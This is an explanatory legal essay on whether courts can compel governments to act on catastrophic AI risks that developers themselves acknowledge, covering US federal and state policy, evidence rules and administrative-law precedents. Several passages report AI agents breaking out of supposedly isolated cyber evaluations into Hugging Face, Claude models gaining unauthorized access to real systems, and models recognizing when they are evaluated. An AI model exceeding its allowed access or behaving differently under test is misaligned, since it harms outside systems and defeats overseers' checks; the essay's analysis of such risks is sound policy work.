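# Judicial review of government inaction on catastrophic AI risks that developers acknowledge

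## What judicial review of inaction is, and what governments have done about AI risk

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body has acted, or failed to act, as the law requires. The body may be a ministry, a regulator, a local council or, in some countries, the legislature. Most cases concern something officials did, such as granting a permit, issuing a rule or turning down an application. A smaller and more difficult group concerns inaction, which covers refusal, delay, non-enforcement and failure to legislate.

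Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have said publicly that their systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, very large economic damage or an irreversible loss of human control. Legislatures and governments have nonetheless set few binding limits on them, which invites lawsuits over government inaction. Courts have ruled on very little of this, so lawyers asking whether a judge could compel such limits draw mostly on older disputes over climate change, nuclear power, genetic engineering and particle colliders.

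### Why inaction is harder to review

When someone challenges a government action, the judge starts with the agency's decision, which usually gives reasons, and the agency's file of the evidence it considered. The judge checks whether the agency had the legal power to decide as it did, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether a reasonable official could have reached that conclusion on that evidence. The judge does not normally consider whether the decision was the best one available. If the decision fails the test, the judge sets it aside and the agency decides again.

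Ordinary judicial review works poorly when the complaint is that a public body failed to act. There may be no decision to review, no record of evidence and no date from which to count the time limit for suing. The judge has to find another standard, usually in a statute that requires the body to do a particular thing. A mandatory duty, which the body must carry out, supplies that standard, but a discretionary power, which it may choose not to use, mostly does not. Setting aside a failure to act also achieves nothing, so the judge must order the body to act and decide how specific to be. The order could require an answer to a request, a decision by a certain date, or a rule with particular contents. With a more specific order, the judge makes more of the choices that a regulator would normally make.

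United States law formally treats omissions like acts. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the basis for most suits against federal agencies, defines agency action to include a "failure to act". But the Act excludes Congress from its definition of an agency, and the Supreme Court has held that the President is not an agency either. A plaintiff therefore has to identify who failed to act before asking whether the failure was unlawful.

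### Five kinds of inaction

A plaintiff's chances differ a good deal among the following situations.

- Refusing a request for rules: an agency receives a rulemaking petition (a formal request to issue, change or repeal a rule) on testing frontier models before release, and denies it.
- Delaying: the agency acknowledges the petition and two years later has neither granted nor denied it.
- Not enforcing: a state attorney general learns that a developer never published the safety plan that state law demands, and brings no case.
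- Not legislating: Congress passes no binding statute on frontier models.
- Legislating too little: a legislature makes developers publish safety plans but gives no official the power to stop a dangerous release.

A plaintiff whose petition has been denied is in almost the same position as one in an ordinary case, with a decision to challenge, reasons for it and an identifiable decision-maker. If the government delays, the plaintiff at least has a date from which to measure the delay. Where a legislature has passed nothing, a plaintiff in a United States federal court has very little basis for a claim and must usually look to a constitution for a duty to act. If measures exist but the plaintiff argues that they fall short, the court needs some way to measure how much would have been enough.

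Whether a court can review inaction also depends on the form of the request. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the United States government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*. The document is an open letter, despite the word "petition" in the headline. It asks no particular agency for a rule, so no official has a legal duty to answer it and a court would have no denial to review.

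### The federal record in the United States

By December 2026 no federal statute set binding safety limits on frontier models. The Associated Press reported on 12 November that Congress had "stopped short of regulating the technology". The report, carried by Boston 25 News, was mainly about a suit by four nonprofits that want a California court to halt development at five companies. The federal government has, however, produced an executive order, a testing framework and an accord with the industry, all voluntary for developers.

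President Donald Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026, with AI executives invited to the Oval Office, but he called off the ceremony at the last moment. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, described the draft as modest, with a window of up to 90 days in which developers could share models with the government before release, and no penalties, licensing or preclearance. Objections from technology figures still stopped it. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, and Lee concluded that federal AI safety regulation was on "indefinite hold". Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, on 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical order. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, pointed out that the window had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

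*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency determine which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Biological weapons and loss of control are not part of that threshold. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), the section that sets out this process cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

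Presidents routinely put clauses like section 5(c) in executive orders, but this one rules out the simplest lawsuit, a claim that agencies carried out the order badly or not at all. Section 5(a) preserves any authority Congress has already given to agencies. A plaintiff who claims that an agency must act on AI has to find the duty in an older statute.

Critics disagree about how voluntary the scheme is. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who says it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who sees a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" under which officials may extend their control over developers. Thierer may be right about the pressure on companies, but informal pressure does not create a legal duty that an outsider could enforce.

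CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the agencies had finished the testing framework by the beginning of August, but gave no details of its contents. A month later it was still confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* was less critical of the secrecy, suggesting that officials have little to hide so far because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that what they learn about offensive cyber capabilities may be worth keeping private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued instead that Congress needs to see the framework to write a law.

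In court, the secrecy would favour the government. Its lawyers could point to an existing framework and deny that the government had failed to act, and the plaintiff could hardly prove the framework inadequate without reading it.

Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies undertook to run internal controls on their models, which should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also undertook to have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no force of federal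 law and carries no penalties (Outlook India, *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*). Its text leaves open the possibility that Congress or agencies may codify the steps "over time".

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. According to the White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team and hire the auditor, and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for internal controls in place. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date. A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the President but does not break the law.

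### State laws, federal attempts to override them, and the new Congress

Binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53, which Lee called the most mature state law in force, applies to frontier developers, and New York has enacted a comparable statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, covering all AI subjects, not only catastrophic risk. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a Washington panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. Fiefia had withdrawn his own bill on safety protocols and incident reports earlier in the year and plans to bring it back.

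The Trump administration has spent a year trying to get rid of state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the steps it has taken. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override any state law that conflicts with it.

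None of these measures is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor the Commission can displace state law without one. The measures may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which covered automated decisions in fields such as hiring and lending, with a weaker notice-based law before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

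Raul (2026), in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, objected that the March proposal would override state laws while setting no federal standards for frontier models. Raul had signed a brief for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon and is not neutral, but the objection matters for litigation because a government that goes to court against other governments' limits on AI has a policy, and a plaintiff would do better to challenge that policy than to challenge its inaction.

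Congress may now act on AI risk. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump responded by promising vetoes (Associated Press, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member takes part, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

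The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the bill to watch. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the plans the two first set out in June would, in exchange, override state AI laws for three years. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

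The bill's strongest clause would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). As described there, the clause would authorize the Secretary to issue an order but would not by itself require one, so a plaintiff seeking to compel an order would still face the problem of discretion.

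The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The United Kingdom relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with the developers' consent. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but two years later it had not introduced a bill.

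### Refusals and silence

Officials made some of these choices openly and explained them. The clearest example is Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill, which the legislature had passed, would have made developers of the costliest models adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer to the attorney general for failures. Newsom objected that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed with the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and a year later he signed SB 53. Wiener has since won a seat in the House of Representatives, where he proposes federal safety standards with fines.

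On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators did not vote on any federal limit for frontier models, so lawyers cannot fairly cite the result as proof that Congress considered such limits and rejected them. The vote fits better with the view that senators wanted to leave the states free to act.

At the federal level, the deliberate refusals came from the President, who cancelled the signing in May, citing China, and disclaimed any licensing power in the June order. Congress is better described as silent. Five weeks before the elections, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that only one AI measure, on consumers' electricity costs, had a plausible chance of passing before the vote.

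These refusals came from a governor vetoing a bill and a president setting policy, and courts seldom review such political judgements. A refusal should otherwise help a plaintiff, since it has a date, an author and reasons. Federal agencies, whose decisions courts routinely review, have written much less about catastrophic AI risk.

### The chain a plaintiff must complete

A plaintiff who wants a court to change any of this needs five things. First, the plaintiff needs evidence of a catastrophic risk serious enough to matter legally. Second, a law must require a particular body to address that risk. Third, the plaintiff must have standing, the legal right to bring the case, which usually requires a personal injury that the court can remedy. Fourth, judges must be able to decide the question without making a choice that belongs to elected officials. Fifth, the judge must be able to write an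 order that officials can obey, and the court must be able to check that they have obeyed it.

Meeting one of the five can make another harder to meet. Evidence that a risk threatens everybody makes the danger look graver but the plaintiff's own injury less distinct. A request that an agency answer a petition by March is easy to justify and supervise, but the agency can comply by denying the petition. A request that the government halt the training of dangerous models would address the risk directly if it succeeded, but it makes each of the five, from the duty onwards, harder to establish.

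## What developers' acknowledgements of risk prove in court

A plaintiff who has to prove a catastrophic risk from AI can start with what the companies have published. Frontier developers have disclosed what they know in open letters, incident reports, stock-market filings and system cards (reports on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards), whereas smokers who sued cigarette makers had to get much of the industry's knowledge from its internal files. These acknowledgements vary considerably in strength, and one that is damaging to the company that made it may be much weaker evidence against a government.

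### General warnings

The best-known warning is among the weakest as evidence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism for extinction. It does show that the heads of three leading developers took the possibility seriously in 2023, so their companies could hardly claim later that nobody foresaw it.

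In 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, Boston 25 News reports. The phrase has no fixed meaning, and the estimate came without a time limit. The time limit matters because a one-in-four chance of disaster within five years would call for a very different response from the same chance spread over a century.

Amodei was more specific about timing in September 2026, when he warned that AI might be only six to 12 months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Even this was a forecast of what AI will be able to do, not a prediction that a swarm would actually take over the internet. That month he also argued in an essay on his personal blog, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the industry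 must slow the rate at which it improves its models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) lists loss of control, misuse and serious economic disruption among his reasons.

### Findings, incidents and filings

A developer's formal finding about a specific model is better evidence, because the company has tested the model against a threshold it wrote beforehand. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. The April 2025 edition of that policy reserved the Critical level for models that could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars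 in economic damage. OpenAI acted on the finding by restricting Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, which makes it difficult for the company to dismiss the designation as rhetoric. But the finding covers only cyber capability, and it applies to the model without the restrictions that ordinary users face.

Incident reports have the advantage of describing events that have already happened. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an outside evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. OpenAI published its own account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August.

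Anthropic has disclosed comparable events. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* mentions evaluations, run with safeguards deliberately removed, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In an earlier case of human misuse, Anthropic said that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets, with a few successful intrusions (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). None of these events came close to causing mass death or very large economic damage. They prove that agents can exceed the limits set for them and that attackers can misuse a model, but the risk of catastrophe still has to be inferred.

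The most carefully worded acknowledgements are in securities filings. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement required before a public share offering in the United States. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and a passage on insurance that plaintiffs will probably find more useful. In that passage, Anthropic warned that, given the scale of harm a catastrophic AI incident could cause, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity or expertise to cover it. Insurers already struggle with ordinary legal claims against AI companies. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic would pay part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors out of its own funds.

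The insurance passage matters in court because judges usually prefer awarding damages after harm occurs to issuing an order beforehand. If neither the company nor its insurers could pay for the harm, damages would be worth little, which is a reason to consider an order to prevent it. However, the passage contains no estimate of how likely such an incident is.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company, its directors and the officers who signed its registration statement if the statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact. This liability gave Anthropic's lawyers good reason to check each sentence of its statement, which the company amended three times in November, on the 2nd, 10th and 17th. But the liability also encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University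 of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

The length of Anthropic's list of risk factors proves little. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's, but 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. A plaintiff should rely on particular passages, such as the one on insurance, that Anthropic could not have copied from another company's prospectus.

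### Using a statement against the company that made it

American courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lifts that bar when a party offers its opponent's own statement. The rule covers statements by people authorized to speak for a company, and by employees about matters within their job while they still hold it. The speaker need not be an expert or have first-hand knowledge. Anthropic could not keep out Amodei's one-in-four estimate by calling it an opinion, although it could argue that the judge or jury should give it little weight.

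The rule applies only against the party that made the statement. A plaintiff cannot use Amodei's estimate as an admission by OpenAI or Google, or OpenAI's finding about Astra as an admission by Anthropic. A plaintiff who sues several developers has to collect each developer's own statements.

The four nonprofits seeking a halt to AI development sued in state court in San Francisco, where California's Evidence Code applies. It is stricter than the federal rules about employees' statements, because the speaker must have had authority to speak for the company on the subject. A chief executive has that authority, but a researcher may not. This could matter because the complaint, according to Common Dreams, relies on current and former employees as well as executives. One of them, former OpenAI safety official David Robinson, warned in October that the risks are "much larger, for example, than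 a single nuclear power station melting down". If he said so after he left, OpenAI can object that the statement is not its own, and the nonprofits would need to call him as a witness.

### Using it against a government

Developers do not speak for the state, so a government can object that their published statements are not its own admissions. Those statements can still help a plaintiff in two ways.

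One use of a developer's acknowledgement of risk is to show what officials knew. If a plaintiff offers OpenAI's announcement of 1 September only to prove that officials had received a warning, the hearsay rule does not apply, because the plaintiff is not relying on the truth of its contents. The plaintiff then needs other evidence that the danger is real. Proof of warning matters most in human-rights law, where a state's duty to protect life can depend on whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a risk.

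A group can also put a developer's statement before an agency. Courts usually review a federal agency's decision without a trial and seldom consider evidence from outside the agency's file. A group asking for rules on frontier models should therefore attach the Astra designation, the Hugging Face reports and the insurance passage to its rulemaking petition. If the agency denies the petition without addressing them, the group can argue that officials ignored an important part of the problem. A system card published a week after the denial will probably not help, and the group may have to petition again.

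It is not safe to assume that the government already has the documents. The Securities and Exchange Commission received Anthropic's S-1, but it reviews filings to protect investors and has no responsibility for the safety of AI models. A judge would not readily assume that the Commerce Department knows whatever the Commission has on file. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that the Commission's staff may ask a company to expand its discussion of risks. Such a request does not amount to agreement with the warning. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

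Outside the United States, admissibility is less of an obstacle. English civil courts accept hearsay under the Civil Evidence Act 1995 and decide how much weight to give it. The European Court of Human Rights has no fixed rules excluding evidence and assesses everything the parties submit. In both settings, lawyers would argue mainly about how convincing a developer's statement is.

### What governments have acknowledged themselves

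Most of these difficulties do not arise when officials acknowledge the risk themselves. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the United Kingdom's deputy prime minister, told the United Nations General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the passage, which matches the Center for AI Safety's sentence word for word. Even if Dowden was only citing the experts, the British government cannot deny that it had heard the warning.

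Six weeks later, on 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The declaration is good evidence of what those governments knew by that date, but it does not impose a legal duty, because it is not a treaty and set no deadline for legislation.

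The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February, is more detailed but less useful as an admission. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute provided the secretariat. The experts wrote independently, so a government did not accept every finding by taking part, but it did receive a long account of the risks. TIME reported that the United States, which had supported the 2025 edition, declined to back this one.

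A plaintiff suing the American government would do better to cite more recent documents. President Trump based the June 2026 order on the models' cyber capabilities, and the September accord also covers biological and chemical risks. The government's lawyers could reply that the government can name a risk without conceding that it is large, but they could not easily deny that the administration had considered the risk. Officials who have tested a model before release may also know more about its dangers than the public does.

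In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature cited concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Because this concern is in a statute, the state would have little room to argue in court that it was unaware of these risks.

Governments' acknowledgements tend to be general, while developers describe particular models and events. A well-prepared case would use the Bletchley Declaration to show that a government knew of the danger and the Astra finding to show how far the danger had developed.

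### Four statements applied to one claim

Suppose a plaintiff claims that a frontier model could cause a catastrophic cyberattack on hospitals and power grids, and that the government should have acted to prevent it. The parties may dispute whether a sensible person would have anticipated this kind of harm (foreseeability), how likely it is (probability), how soon it could happen (imminence), and whether somebody's conduct is linked to it (causation). The table shows how far four of the acknowledgements support each point.

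| Statement | Foreseeability | Probability | Imminence | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's one-in-four estimate, 2025 | Yes, for AI disasters in general | Weakly: a number with no time limit | No | No |
| OpenAI's Critical designation of Astra, September 2026 | Yes, for severe cyberattacks | No | Partly: the capability already exists | Partly: it links the danger to a named model |
| OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, August 2026 | Yes, for agents breaking into outside systems | Weakly: one event gives no rate | Partly: agents have already done it | Yes, for a real break-in on a small scale |
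| Anthropic's insurance passage, October 2026 | Yes, for very large losses | No | No | No |

Foreseeability is easy to prove, since all four statements support it. The statements are weakest as evidence of probability. Only Amodei gives a figure, and it concerns AI's whole future, of which a cyberattack on hospitals is a small part. His later warning of six to 12 months would strengthen the case on imminence if the plaintiff could show what he based it on. Courts also differ on how large a risk must be to give anyone a right to sue.

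Causation is harder to prove when the defendant is a government, because the plaintiff has to show that official action would have reduced the danger. The Hugging Face report does not address this. Some of the better evidence comes from Anthropic's prospectus. According to NDTV Profit, the company warned investors that other developers might take fewer precautions and that its own safeguards might not make up for the difference. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. If that reading is right, a binding rule could achieve restraint that voluntary action cannot. The plaintiff would still have to identify the rule and show that it would work.

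### Objections to the evidence

Executives have commercial reasons to talk about danger. Calling a product powerful enough to end civilization also advertises it, and safety rules may burden a company's smaller competitors more. Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control?* reports that rivals and White House officials accuse Anthropic of overstating worst cases to slow competitors. That is a fair objection to statements made in interviews and essays.

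The marketing theory is less convincing for documents that hurt the company's interests. OpenAI restricted access to a flagship product because of the Astra finding, and the report on Hugging Face was an embarrassment. thezvi finds that Anthropic's S-1, a document meant to help sell shares, mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot". That is one commentator's reading, but the marketing theory predicts the opposite. White House officials who say that the warnings are exaggerated have also clearly read them, so they can defend their inaction only by showing that their assessment was reasonable.

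Developers can also point to the reassuring parts of their own reports. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Quoting only the first statement will not help a plaintiff much, because Rule 106 lets the other side insist that the court consider the rest of the document at the same time.

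The plaintiff can answer with Anthropic's doubts about its own tests. The company wrote in its draft prospectus that models may recognize when they are being evaluated, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Eastern Eye. It also warned that some capabilities could stay hidden until after release. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic said in the S-1 that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate, and that people might get around them or staff might disable them by accident. These passages weaken the case for a low risk rating but don't prove that the risk is high. If the tests are unreliable, the level of risk is unknown, and how much that helps the plaintiff depends on whether the law in question requires officials to act under uncertainty.

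Disagreement among experts raises the same problem. Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of an existential catastrophe, and that most experts who warn of one do not claim that it is likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They attribute estimates of 10% or more for extinction to the same researchers, but those estimates come from a separate survey by AI Impacts, a research group, whose median answer was 5%. A government's lawyer would quickly find this error. Still, even a 5% risk would be intolerable for most technologies, and experts who argue over whether a risk is 1% or 20% agree that it exists. Druzin and colleagues rely on this when they argue that lack of certainty cannot justify doing nothing. An agency would answer that it may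 choose between qualified experts, and American courts often accept that answer.

### Whether lawsuits discourage candour

If any frank sentence about risk may be quoted in a complaint, a company's lawyers will advise its engineers to write fewer of them. Companies would worry about a case like the four nonprofits' suit, which relies on the developers' own warnings in seeking a halt to their work. The public could also lose information, since much of what outsiders know about dangerous capabilities comes from tests that developers chose to publish. The nonprofits filed in November 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured an effect.

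Mandatory disclosure is the most direct reply, because a company cannot withdraw a warning that the law requires. Securities law already required the risk factors in the S-1. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. These rules are better at securing facts than candid opinions. A company can satisfy many of them with standard phrases, and thezvi describes S-1 filings in general as mostly repetitious boilerplate. No statute could make a chief executive tell an interviewer how likely he thinks disaster is, but a court would lose little if he stopped, because such estimates carry so little weight.

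Whistleblower protections can help reveal facts that a company leaves out of its own statements. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. A salesperson or an engineer on another team with the same evidence would have to rely on general employment law. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

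Lawmakers could also limit how litigants use safety reports. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and controllers report mistakes to that system in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. Congress has separately barred litigants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits. People injured in air crashes can still sue, but must prove the cause with other evidence.

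Federal Rule of Evidence 407 gives AI developers limited protection. Under the rule, a plaintiff cannot use safeguards that a company added after an accident to prove that the company was at fault. Most federal courts have held that the rule does not cover the company's investigation of the accident, so a court hearing a negligence case would probably exclude OpenAI's new controls but admit its report on Hugging Face. This gives developers some reason to publish less about the next incident. That reason is weaker when the defendant is a government, because the developer then pays no damages and at worst faces a rule that also binds its competitors.

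## Suing United States federal agencies that refuse or delay

A plaintiff needs a law that requires someone in government to act, as well as evidence of danger. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) gives people a right to ask a federal agency for a rule, requires the agency to answer, and provides ways to sue if it refuses or delays. But a duty to protect people from dangerous AI would have to come from the statute that gave the agency its powers, and most claims of this kind would struggle to show that the statute imposes one.

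### The petition and the duty to answer

Section 553(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to let any "interested person" petition for rulemaking. Section 555(b) requires them to conclude matters presented to them within a reasonable time. If an agency denies a written request, section 555(e) requires it to give prompt notice and a brief statement of the grounds.

An agency can refuse a petition for testing of frontier models with a two-page reply, but it cannot lawfully ignore the petition. If the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 open letter had sent their demand to the Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), citing a statute and proposing the text of a rule, officials would have had to answer.

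The petition's wording matters because it defines what the agency has refused. Officials can answer a general request for "action on AI safety" by saying they are already acting, but that would not answer a request for a rule requiring developers to report dangerous test results within 30 days.

### Challenging a refusal to make a rule

If an agency denies a petition, the petitioner can ask a court to set the denial aside under section 706(2)(A) as "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The leading case is *Massachusetts v. EPA*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in 2007.

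In 1999 a group of private organizations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA's administrator "shall" set standards for any air pollutant from new cars that, in the administrator's judgement, contributes to pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. The EPA denied the petition in 2003. It claimed that carbon dioxide was not an "air pollutant" under the Act, and that regulating would be unwise at that time even if it had the power to do so.

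In Massachusetts v. EPA, the Supreme Court found that Massachusetts had standing and held that judges can review the denial of a rulemaking petition. It described that review as "extremely limited" and "highly deferential", but still rejected both the EPA's claim that it lacked authority and its policy reasons for not regulating. The Court held that the Clean Air Act's definition of a pollutant plainly covered carbon dioxide. The EPA's policy reasons were that voluntary programmes already existed, that regulation could interfere with the President's negotiations with developing countries, that a piecemeal approach would be inefficient and that the science was uncertain. The majority held that the word "judgment" in the Act was "not a roving license to ignore the statutory text", and that these reasons had nothing to do with whether greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the question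 Congress had told the EPA to answer.

That left the EPA with three lawful options. It could find that the gases were dangerous and regulate them, find that they did not contribute to climate change, or reasonably explain why it could not or would not decide. Uncertainty was an adequate explanation only if it was so profound that the EPA could not form a reasoned judgement. The Court did not decide whether the EPA had to find the gases dangerous, or whether policy concerns could affect what it did after making that finding.

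An official rejecting a petition on frontier models today would probably give very similar reasons: the September accord, the voluntary testing framework, competition with China, the wish for a single national standard and disagreement among experts. The similarity makes the case attractive to AI plaintiffs, but it can mislead them. The EPA's reasons failed because the Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate once it found a danger. Where Congress has only allowed an agency to make rules, competition with China may be a relevant reason not to make them.

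Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that even the Clean Air Act did not limit the EPA's reasons for postponing a judgement. All five members of the majority have since left the Court, so a plaintiff who wants to extend the holding to a statute that constrains an agency less cannot assume the current Court would be as receptive.

### Challenging a refusal to enforce

Refusals to enforce existing law are much harder to challenge. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for warnings on the drugs' labels, seizures from prisons and prosecutions. They argued that nobody had approved the drugs for executions and that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. The FDA refused, partly because it doubted its jurisdiction and partly because it claimed discretion not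 to act.

The Court held that judges should presume such decisions unreviewable, as matters "committed to agency discretion by law" under section 701(a)(2). Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency deciding whether to enforce has to weigh its staff and money, its chances of success and its other cases, and knows more about these than a judge does. He added that an agency that does nothing does not coerce anyone, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but thought the presumption "fundamentally at odds with rule-of-law principles". He would have reviewed the refusal and deferred to the FDA's reasons.

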